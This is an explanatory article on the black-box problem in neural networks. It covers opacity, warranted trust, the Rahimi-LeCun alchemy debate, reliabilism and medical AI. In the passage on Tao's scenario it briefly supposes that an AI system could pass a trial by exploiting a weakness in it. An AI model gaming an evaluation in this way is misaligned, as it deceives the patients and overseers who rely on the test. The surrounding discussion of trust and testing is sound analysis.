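# The black-box problem in deep learning, and whether unexplained architectural choices undermine trust in neural networks

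## What the black-box problem is

In deep learning, the "black-box problem" refers to several gaps in what people know about neural networks, chiefly how a trained network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a computer adjusts automatically from examples. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds such networks with many layers. Engineers can inspect every number and repeat every calculation, but they usually cannot say why the network gave one answer rather than another. A related complaint is that engineers often choose a design because it scored well in an experiment, without being able to explain why it did.

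The problem predates deep learning's commercial success. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He had to test the network on many images to find the cause. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the road's direction, and the bridge broke that pattern. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 *Nature* feature reprinted in *Scientific American*, describes the incident.

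### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has to judge whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A real one takes in many thousands of pixels. This one takes in three numbers, the average brightness of three regions of the film: 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Its first layer has two units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. If the first unit has weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.4 and the constant −0.3, its sum is

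$$1.5 \times 0.8 - 2.0 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.7,$$

and it passes on 0.7. Let the second unit's sum come to −0.3, so that it passes on 0. A final unit weights these two results by 2.0 and 1.2, adds the constant −0.9 to get 0.5, and converts that score into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The network's answer is 0.62, or a 62% chance of pneumonia.

Without the nonlinearity, two layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one, so extra layers would add nothing.

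Training changes the network's weights, which start out random. This network has eleven, counting the constants. For each film in the training set, the computer measures the error between the network's answer and a radiologist's label, then uses calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the radiologist found pneumonia on this film and the step size is 0.1, the weight of 2.0 rises to about 2.026. The second unit output zero, so its own weights don't change until another film activates it. Training consists of repeating these steps over thousands of films.

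People choose the rest before training begins. The architecture is the network's structure, which here is three inputs, two units, the nonlinearity and one output. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and training does not change. Some, such as width and depth, describe the architecture, while others, such as the learning rate (the step size), describe the training. The random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, including the starting weights and the order of the films. Two runs that differ only in their seed will generally finish with different weights.

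A person can work through a network with eleven weights by hand. In a network with millions of weights, what training has stored is spread over the strengths of many connections, so it cannot be looked up in a single place as it could in a conventional database.

Most current language models use an architecture called a transformer, which stacks many copies of one block. The model first turns each fragment of text, called a token, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Inside a block, the attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores how relevant the other tokens are, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to average information from those tokens. A feed-forward layer, which is a much wider version of the small network above, then processes each token's vector separately. Normalization rescales the vectors to a standard size so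 that the numbers don't become too large or too small as they pass through many blocks. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to compute a change. In one common arrangement, a block turns $x$ into $y = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$ and then $y$ into $z = y + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(y))$. A network that reads X-rays can use the same block if it first cuts the film into square patches and treats them as tokens. Designers can change every part of this architecture. For example, they can normalize after the addition instead of before it, widen the feed-forward layer, or swap its nonlinearity.

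### Four things "black box" can mean

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that the literature has not adequately explained why, when, and for whom the black-box problem is a problem. One difficulty is that people use the phrase for at least four kinds of ignorance, any one of which can apply to the X-ray network without the others.

People who call a neural network a black box most often mean that nobody can say how the trained network reaches an output. Suppose a hospital uses a network with twenty million weights. Its developers have published the weights and can defend every architectural choice, and mathematicians have proved that training this architecture on films of this kind yields a low error rate. Nobody can yet tell a radiologist why the network flagged one particular film. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes several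 degrees of this ignorance. A user may lack the technical training to understand the system, which the researcher Jenna Burrell called opacity as technical illiteracy. An expert may have the training but face too many connections to examine. Or a system may be opaque in principle, to developers and users alike, because training has set part of the program without human oversight.

A theorist who calls a network a black box is more likely to mean that nobody can explain why training works so well. Classical learning theory gives clean guarantees for models with a convex error surface, one shaped like a bowl, where every downhill path leads to the bottom. A neural network's error surface is not convex, and the network often has more weights than training examples. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that such networks still train and generalize better than classical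 theory can guarantee or explain, though it argues that pieces of a new theory are already emerging. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, is organized around similar questions, including why reducing error step by step finds useful weights at all. The same puzzle can arise for the eleven-weight network, even though a radiologist can follow each output by hand, the designers chose two units to keep it readable, and the hospital has all the numbers. There may still be no way to prove that training from a random start will find good weights.

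Designers may also not know why their own architectural choices work, which is a separate problem. An even simpler X-ray network, with no middle layer, adds up weighted measurements of the film and converts the total into a probability. Its outputs are easy to follow. Its training is also well understood because, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. The team tried versions with eight, twelve and twenty measurements and kept the one with twelve because it made the fewest errors on held-out films. They can't say why twelve works better than twenty, except by pointing to the score. Their design rationale, the reason given for an architectural choice, is a test result without an explanation. Deep learning practice relies heavily on such rationales. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of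 Deep Learning* concedes that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in day-to-day work, which critics inside the field have likened to alchemy.

Finally, a developer may withhold what it knows. A company could sell the hospital that same twelve-measurement network but keep the weights and a full record of the reasons behind the network to itself. The network would then be a black box to the hospital but not to the company. A law or purchasing contract could quickly end this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure, but that wouldn't help when nobody has an explanation to disclose.

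A commercial X-ray product built on a large network may well have all four problems. They need different remedies, and progress on one may not help with the others. For example, publishing an architecture does not explain any of the network's outputs, and designers could not learn why their architecture outperformed the alternatives from a technique that explained every output.

### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

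Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines both more exactly in terms of a contract, which is a particular behaviour that the user expects. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of meeting it. A person trusts the model to meet the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so trust requires some risk to her. For the X-ray network, one contract might be "miss no more than five in a hundred pneumonias among this hospital's patients". Another might be "perform equally well on films from the portable machine", and a network could meet the first but fail the second.

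Jacovi and colleagues use the word "trust" only for machines to which people attribute intentions, and call it "reliance" for other machines. The distinction matters little for a radiologist deciding whether to act on a result, and the wider sense of trust as willingness to rely covers both.

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's real ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Suppose a radiologist relies on the network because its viewer looks polished. If someone replaced the network with a worse one behind the same screen, her confidence would stay the same, so her trust was unwarranted even while the good network was running. A colleague who relies on the network because of its monthly error audit would lose confidence after the swap, so his trust is warranted. Their protocol for experiments is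 to measure people's trust, damage or improve the model, and measure trust again. Distrust can also be warranted, when it comes from the model's real inability to keep the contract. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, likewise treats trustworthiness as the proper basis for trust, so that users neither overtrust a system nor mistrust it.

In this account, warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the model actually reached its decision and finds that this matches her idea of sound reasoning, as when a doctor cites good studies for a diagnosis. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. It requires no explanation of the network, but it is only as good as the evaluation. The test films have to resemble those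 the network will later process, and the score has to measure what the contract specifies.

A design rationale doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it is neither a step in the network's reasoning nor a record of its behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust based on confidence in the developer as trust between people, passed on by proxy, and exclude it from their definition of warranted trust. So it seems that a design rationale can help to warrant trust in the X-ray network only if it bears on what the network can do. "We chose this layer because it gives the same answer when the patient stands slightly to the left" would qualify, but a reason that shows only that the team was thoughtful would support trust only in the team.

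### Interpretability and explanation

In ordinary use, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works, and an explanation is an account of why it gave a particular output. In the research literature, however, Lipton found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas, which he sorts into two groups.

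Lipton's first category is transparency, which means understanding how the model works, and he divides it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every step in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to predict what it will produce. Lipton wrote that deep learning lacked algorithmic transparency, because nobody could guarantee in advance that its powerful training methods would work on a new problem. His second category is post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information out of a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. Examples include a caption, a heat map laid over an X-ray, or a set of similar past cases.

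By these definitions, it is only partly true that simple models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to work through by hand than a compact neural network, and its weights can change sign depending on which other inputs the modeller includes. Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter standard for explanation than Lipton's second heading, post-hoc explanation, which may be plausible and misleading. For them, intrinsic trust requires the user to grasp the model's true reasoning process. Two research teams can therefore both say they have "explained" an X-ray network and mean quite different things.

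Lipton also argues that people want interpretability when a test score fails to capture what they care about in use. His example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the risk low. Lipton's scheme does not cover a designer's reasons for choosing an architecture, because his concept of transparency concerns only the model and its training algorithm.

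### The critique in 2026

AI developers themselves acknowledge that they do not fully understand their models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). In September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the makers of such models still do not know exactly how the models work, or what they can do when they operate autonomously alongside other AI systems. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark is about effects on the world, which would be hard to foresee even with a fully explained network.

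In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is advancing fast enough to outpace people's understanding of how it works. Horvitz's website lists their article as *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, in the journal *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they say that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that human understanding of AI is shrinking while AI systems get better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong. If one program proposes an architecture and another tests it, there may be no human designer who can explain the choice. The missing reasons would then result more from automated design than from engineers' poor habits.

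In an earlier paper, *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and two colleagues (2025) give a mechanism for the concern. They argue that models increasingly improve through autonomous learning loops, synthetic data and stand-in measures of success, none of which rewards a model for staying intelligible to people. For example, a model that has to prove the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers might start with generating functions, an advanced technique, when a short induction would do, and a human partner could no longer check the work. Their remedy uses another definition of intelligibility, under which a strong model's solution is intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over at random points without ruining the result. During training, the two models write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which one continues, and the strong model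 earns a reward only if the joint answer is right.

West and colleagues tried this on grade-school arithmetic problems with two versions of a small language model, the first of which had learned a special notation that the second did not use. Within twenty training updates, the first version's use of the notation fell from 99% to zero, and it remained more accurate than the second. The method makes a model's written solutions easier to check, but it leaves the network as opaque as before, because being able to continue a partly written solution reveals nothing about the computation that produced it.

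## Arguments over whether trust requires an explanation

A critic who says that an unexplained architecture undermines trust has to get from what designers don't know to what users should do. The reasoning can run in four steps:

1. The designers of a network cannot say why its architecture works.
2. If they cannot say that, nobody can predict where the network will fail.
3. Trust in a network is warranted only if somebody can predict where it will fail.
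4. So trust in the network is unwarranted.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, but "predict where it will fail" is ambiguous. It could mean knowing which individual films an X-ray network will misread. Nobody can do that for a large network or for a radiologist, so on this reading step 3 would rule out trusting doctors. It could also mean knowing how often the network fails and under what conditions, for example on films from a portable machine. Warranted trust plausibly requires this. But people can often learn an error rate by counting errors, without knowing why the architecture works, so on this reading step 2 needs a defence. The argument fails if it uses the first meaning in step 2 and the second in step 3.

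### Rahimi's alchemy speech

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written a decade earlier. Rahimi argued in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, the comparison was partly a compliment. Alchemists had discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, and machine-learning researchers had built programs that could beat people at Go and recognize voices. But alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to dismantle two thousand years of alchemical theory.

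Much of Rahimi's evidence concerned gradient descent, which trains a network in small steps that reduce its error. He showed a two-layer network on which it failed to settle at a minimum. He also described training runs that changed drastically after minor changes to the software. In some, the only change was the order in which the computer added the same numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly alters the total, and that was enough to lead training to a very different solution.

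Another run had collapsed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up post, Rahimi and Recht conceded that this example was an ordinary bug. The run used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides one of its running averages by $1-\beta_2^t$ at step $t$. The new rounding changed the setting $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 1, so the divisor became zero.

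Rahimi also criticized the use of batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals between layers and usually speeds up training. He complained that researchers used it everywhere without understanding why it helped. The addendum repeats this complaint but also says that the technique works amazingly well in practice, a sentence he had left out on stage because he was nervous.

In Rahimi's view, how much this matters depends on what people are building. He said alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, a line Live Science quotes in *Google AI Expert*. But researchers, he said, were now building systems that govern health care and influence elections. He wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy", according to Synced's transcription.

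The speech supports step 1 of the argument well but barely supports step 2. Rahimi's examples are mostly of training going wrong, which engineers usually notice at once. A network that never learned to read X-rays would not be put to use in a hospital. He gave no example of a finished network that passed its tests and then failed in use because nobody could explain its architecture. Nor did he think every user needs an explanation, since he told the audience that he had been happy to fly to the conference although he only vaguely understood how aeroplanes work.

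Reports of Rahimi's speech differ on what problem he was describing. Synced equates it with the difficulty of explaining why a model gave a particular output. Hutson, in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, a 2018 news report in *Science*, distinguishes the two problems and says Rahimi was complaining that researchers have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. Hutson's account is closer to what Rahimi said. His proposed remedies were also for designers. He and several colleagues later recommended deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still worked.

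### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the word "alchemy" insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this order was natural because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

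LeCun also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. He said the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that neural networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training on a non-convex error surface would converge. He compared this to searching for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

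LeCun's examples show that waiting for a theory can delay useful inventions, but not that people were right to trust those inventions in the meantime. Steam boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, and engineers made boilers safer partly through pressure tests and construction codes. This history gives some support to both men, since the early engines were both useful and dangerous, and much of the eventual safety came from careful testing.

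Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. LeCun accepted step 1, at least for the time being, since he granted that theory had not caught up with practice. Rahimi did not ask anyone to stop using unexplained methods. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he replied that the problem was one of teaching more than of theory. Experienced researchers had built intuitions by running huge numbers of experiments, while newcomers saw only entire models that seemed to work by magic. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let the experts pass on what they knew. LeCun answered that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

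In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht moved further from demanding theory. The rigour they most wanted was better experiments, like those physicists use to isolate one cause at a time, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post on the exchange, accordingly concludes that LeCun was arguing partly against points Rahimi had not made. Another post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, agrees with LeCun about practical work but argues that anyone trying to understand a subject can sensibly start with the simplest cases and build from there.

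### How a design was found and how it was tested

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because of experiments, and the daydream has no bearing on whether it is correct. By the same reasoning, it should not matter to a hospital whether a team derived a network's architecture from a theorem or stumbled on it, provided that someone tested the finished network properly.

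The proviso matters because trial and error can spoil the test. Suppose a team tries fifty architectures, each of which would read 90% of films correctly in the long run, and scores them all on 400 test films. Chance alone will spread the scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. If the luck of each design were independent of the others', the best of the fifty would score about 2.25 standard deviations above average, or 93.4%. The team would then report an accuracy that its network does not have. (Designs scored on the same films tend to share their luck, so the real inflation would usually be smaller.) A team with a good reason for picking one architecture in advance would avoid the problem. So would a team that searched blindly and then tested the winner once on new films.

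In this case, the missing rationale weakens the evidence for trust, but the hospital can restore that evidence without learning the rationale. *An Addendum to Alchemy* complains that empirical work in deep learning had come to mean "beating benchmarks". If researchers reuse the same benchmark for years, searching for an architecture becomes hard to separate from testing it.

### Philosophical accounts of opacity

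Step 2 is an inference from ignorance about the architecture to ignorance about failures. Philosophers have described several kinds of ignorance about computer systems, and not all of them support this inference.

The best-known account of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, who developed it for computer simulations. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* uses his definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if, because she is human, she cannot know them all. The eleven-weight X-ray network is opaque to someone who has never seen its weights but stops being so after an afternoon with pencil and paper, while a network with twenty million weights will remain opaque to everybody.

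*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) describes opacity in practical terms, as an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the decision. On this view, inspecting the steps takes time and effort, which people can weigh against the benefit of the output. Schliesser points out that physicists kept using certain Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling, even though nobody could follow them in practice. Human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way.

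Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. A hospital with full access to its X-ray network could largely achieve structural and run transparency by reading the code and logging every number. It would still lack functional transparency if nobody could describe the procedure that the trained weights carry out. The rounding bug in Rahimi's speech shows why the other two kinds matter as well. The designers could have had a perfect rationale for their architecture and still missed the bug, because it came from the way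 one machine stored a number.

Florian Boge, in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), argues that deep learning is opaque in two ways. People cannot follow how the network gets from input to output, which is also true of many large simulations. Nor can they say what the network has learned from its data that makes its predictions succeed. A climate scientist who loses track of a simulation's calculations still knows that its equations describe air and heat, because people wrote them, whereas nobody specifies in advance which features of an image a network trained on X-rays will use.

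Boge's second kind of opacity is the most directly relevant to failure. If Dean Pomerleau had known that his steering network was following roadside grass, he could have predicted trouble on bridges without any theory of why his architecture worked. He probably would not have learned about the grass from such a theory, because the network picked up that habit from its training images. So an explanation of the architecture seems neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting failures of this sort. It can still help with other kinds of failure. If a layer gives the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture, the network's designers can rule out one kind of error before training starts.

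### Reliability without insight

Step 3 has drawn the most philosophical criticism, largely from people who think a good enough record can justify belief on its own. They start from process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a child who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even though she doesn't know how vision works.

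In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapt this theory to computers under the name "computational reliabilism". They accept that people cannot survey every step of a large simulation and argue that its results can give knowledge anyway. They name four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program computes what its makers intended and that the results agree with the world;
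- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the model's assumptions;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the system.

A design rationale could contribute to the last of these, but the scheme doesn't require one. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the position to algorithms generally. He calls justification through transparency internal, because it depends on what people can show about the algorithm's workings, and offers reliabilism as an external alternative.

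The protein-folding program AlphaFold is probably the best case for the view that a good record can justify trust without an explanation. Beisbart (2026), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s October 2026 survey *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, relates that in 2018 AlphaFold won a regular competition for predicting the shapes of proteins, and that its successor did far better in 2020. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. Given that record, Beisbart finds it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction, or at least that the prediction is an excellent approximation. AlphaFold has two advantages that few hospital systems share. The competition's organizers use structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so a program cannot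 do well by having seen the answers. The physics of folding also stays the same from year to year.

One objection is that reliability doesn't help people who have no way of recognizing it. The radiologist who trusts a network because its viewer looks polished may happen to be using a good one. A simple reliabilist could then call her beliefs justified, although her trust would be unwarranted by the test of Jacovi and colleagues. Duran (2023) partly answers this objection by requiring that people identify suitable indicators of reliability. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) go further in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They argue that a person who acts on a result needs a justification available to her, and that judgments of reliability must take account of the ethical stakes. She can seldom do all the checking herself, so institutions have to divide the work. In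 a hospital, physicists might test the scanner and statisticians might audit the errors, with the radiologist knowing that both have done so.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* also accepts reliability as a reason to believe a system's output, but denies that it always justifies deploying the system. Where a deployment needs moral justification, the paper calls for robust human processes around the machine's outputs. For example, even if a network predicted missed medical appointments correctly nine times in ten, its accuracy would not settle whether a clinic may double-book the patients it flags.

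Duede argues that belief in deep learning's reliability cannot be reduced to the reasons people have for believing in scientific instruments or experts. Koskinen (2023) thinks that scientists can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, because the systems are not agents, and that opacity makes this reliance blind. Scientists normally manage their dependence on other people's work through relationships between responsible agents, who can answer for what they did. This is a good reason to want somebody accountable for a network, but less clearly a reason to want an explanation of its architecture, since an institution can answer for an error audit without that explanation.

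### The comparison with drugs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against the demand for explanations in health care. He describes this as a demand that a system, or the expert who relies on it, show how a decision rests on a causal model of the field and on the field's principles. He replies that doctors often cannot meet this standard for their own treatments. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they have given lithium to patients with bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Clinical trials and experience justified the use of both drugs.

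Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients taking two of the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. Plausible explanations for design choices in neural networks deserve similar caution.

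The computer scientist Regina Barzilay makes a related comparison in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, pointing out that doctors use MRI scanners without really understanding how they work. This analogy is weaker than the one with aspirin, because physicists understand MRI and can explain it to doctors, whereas for most of aspirin's history nobody knew how it worked.

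The drug comparison depends on the trial, and many medical networks have lacked adequate trials. A 2019 review of 69 studies, described in Undark, found that deep learning tools performed as well as health professionals, but few of the studies had compared the two on the same data. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, says in the same article that his biggest concern is that no one really knows how well the new models work. He considers black boxes common in medicine and does not object to them, but he wants to know the models' rates of false positives and false negatives over time.

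A trial can also establish less than it appears to. In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used AI software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and later trials found that it helped patients. Durán uses the case as an example. The trials justify the belief that baricitinib works, and would do so even if the drug had been chosen at random. They provide little evidence about whether the software's next suggestion will work. A drug proposed by software gets its own trial, but a hospital cannot run a trial on every film that a network reads. It has to trust the process that produces the readings, so it needs evidence about that process.

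*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) discusses a harder case, which the mathematician Terence Tao raised in an October 2026 talk. He asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment produced by an AI system if it had a certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understood how the system had found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would obviously accept. According to Hullman, the scenario depends on the possibility that the system passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. The comparison between neural networks and drugs is weakest on this point, because no one optimized aspirin to pass a test, while training selects a network for its score. A team that tries many architectures adds another round of selection, so a flaw in the scoring is more likely to matter.

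### Where a track record stops

The main objection to reliabilism is that a track record covers only conditions like those it came from. In those conditions, it can be very informative. If a network missed 5% of pneumonias, it would catch 59 randomly chosen pneumonia cases in a row with probability $0.95^{59}$, or slightly under 5%. A hospital that sees such a run has fairly strong evidence that the miss rate is below 5%, even without a theory of the architecture.

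Now suppose that the network misses 2% of pneumonias on films from a fixed machine and 30% on films from a portable one. If 5% of the test cases come from the portable machine, the overall miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%,$$

which satisfies a contract of no more than five in a hundred. A second hospital uses the portable machine for half its patients. Its miss rate will be 16%. The network is the same, and the first hospital measured its performance correctly. The trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the data people used to build and test a network and the data it meets in use. Zachary Lipton makes a similar point in Undark, where he says that historical medical data seldom represent any real-world process, because people have cobbled them together from many sources.

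A reliabilist can reply that the first hospital described the process too broadly, since the network was reliable at reading films from the fixed machine but not at reading chest films in general. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem. Hospital staff face it in practice when they decide which differences between patients and machines to test separately, and they can easily test the wrong ones. Pomerleau had no reason to keep a separate score for roads without grass until the vehicle swerved. Knowing what a network has learned would help in choosing what to test, and so would Kohane's error rates over time, although monitoring catches a failure only after some patients have suffered it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can interpret from the outset.

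Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, limits the understanding people can get from the model much more than its complexity does. A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs can have a strong link, because dermatologists already have evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is malignant. A network said to detect sexual orientation from faces has a weak link, however well it scores, because there is little independent evidence about the meaning of the patterns it finds.

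Sullivan writes about understanding, but it seems reasonable to extend her view to trust. Doctors know that pneumonia makes parts of the lung look denser on a chest film in every hospital, which gives them some reason to expect a network's record of detecting it at one hospital to carry over to another. They would have much less reason to expect this of a network that used chest films to predict which patients would miss their next appointment. But knowing that films contain signs of pneumonia does not show that a particular network uses them. It may rely on some other feature that happens to accompany the disease in its training data. Sullivan's view therefore shifts attention away from the network's complexity and architecture, but it is still necessary to find out what the network has learned.

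### Which premises are empirical

Beisbart writes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established philosophical field, and the encyclopedia entry treats the opacity of AI systems and the justification of their results separately. The four-step argument connects the two, and much of that connection can be tested empirically.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about designers. Researchers could test it by asking designers to predict, before an experiment is run, which of two architectures will do better and why. Experiments that remove one component at a time would then show whether the stated reason was the real one, and a proof might explain some components without any experiment. The answer may differ between parts of a network.

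Step 2 is also empirical, and the argument depends heavily on it. It would gain support if it were easier to predict where networks fail when their designers had explained them in advance than when a team had chosen them for their scores. Accurate forecasts of error rates at new hospitals, for architectures that nobody can explain, would weaken it. Developers could also test it by retraining the same architecture with different random seeds. If the resulting networks score equally well on held-out films but fail on different patients, a condition known as underspecification, even a complete explanation of the architecture would not let anyone predict where a particular network will fail. That result would also weaken the reliabilists' position, since equal scores would no longer indicate equal reliability.

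Step 3 is partly a judgement about values. Evidence can show how well an error rate measured in one place holds in another, and whether studying a network's internals reveals failures that ordinary testing missed. People still have to decide how exact a prediction they should require before relying on a network, and how many missed pneumonias a hospital should accept for faster readings.

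## What mathematics can and cannot justify before training

Mathematicians can justify some architectural choices before anyone trains a network. For these choices, step 1 of the four-step argument is false, because the designers can say why their design should work. But such choices are a minority, and a valid mathematical justification may reveal little about how the trained network will behave on patients.

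### Why designers can rarely derive an architecture

If designers knew exactly which function a network had to compute, mathematics could sometimes dictate the architecture. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives a recipe for a network that squares any number between 0 and 1. Its nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU network with one input can only draw straight pieces joined at corners, so it approximates the curve $x^2$ by

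$$x - \sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{g_s(x)}{4^s},$$

where $g_s$ is a zigzag with $2^{s-1}$ teeth. Each extra layer of three units doubles the number of straight pieces and cuts the largest error to a quarter. With four layers the network has 56 weights, counting the constants, and is never wrong by more than 1/1024. With nine layers it has 131 weights and an error below one in a million. Nobody has to train it.

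The designers of an X-ray network have no formula for turning pixels into a correct diagnosis. If they had one, they would program it directly. They know the correct diagnosis only for some thousands of labelled films, and infinitely many functions match all those labels but give different diagnoses for the next film.

Designers also cannot calculate in advance which weights training will find. In linear regression, a single formula gives the best weights for any data set, so a statistician who compares two models is comparing the best version of each. A neural network has no such formula, because its error surface is not convex. For example, suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, its squared error is $(ab-1)^2$. The error is zero at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but it is 1 halfway between them,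 at $a=b=0$. A convex surface cannot rise between two minima like this. The surface is also flat at the halfway point, so training that started there would never change the weights. How well an architecture performs therefore depends on the weights that training reaches, which may be worse than the best ones possible.

The choices made in designing and training a network interact. The best learning rate depends on the network's width, and the right starting weights depend on its depth and whether it has residual connections. Ten choices with three options each make 59,049 combinations, and a team that tunes one choice at a time can miss the best one.

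Depth is a basic choice that theory seldom settles. Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, write that people still decide how many layers a task needs almost entirely by trial and error or automated search. They propose a more principled method for residual networks, which treats the layers as a discrete approximation of a process that changes smoothly with depth. After a round of training, they estimate how much each gap between neighbouring layers contributes to the approximation error. They add a layer in the gap that contributes most, start its weights halfway between those of its neighbours, and train again.

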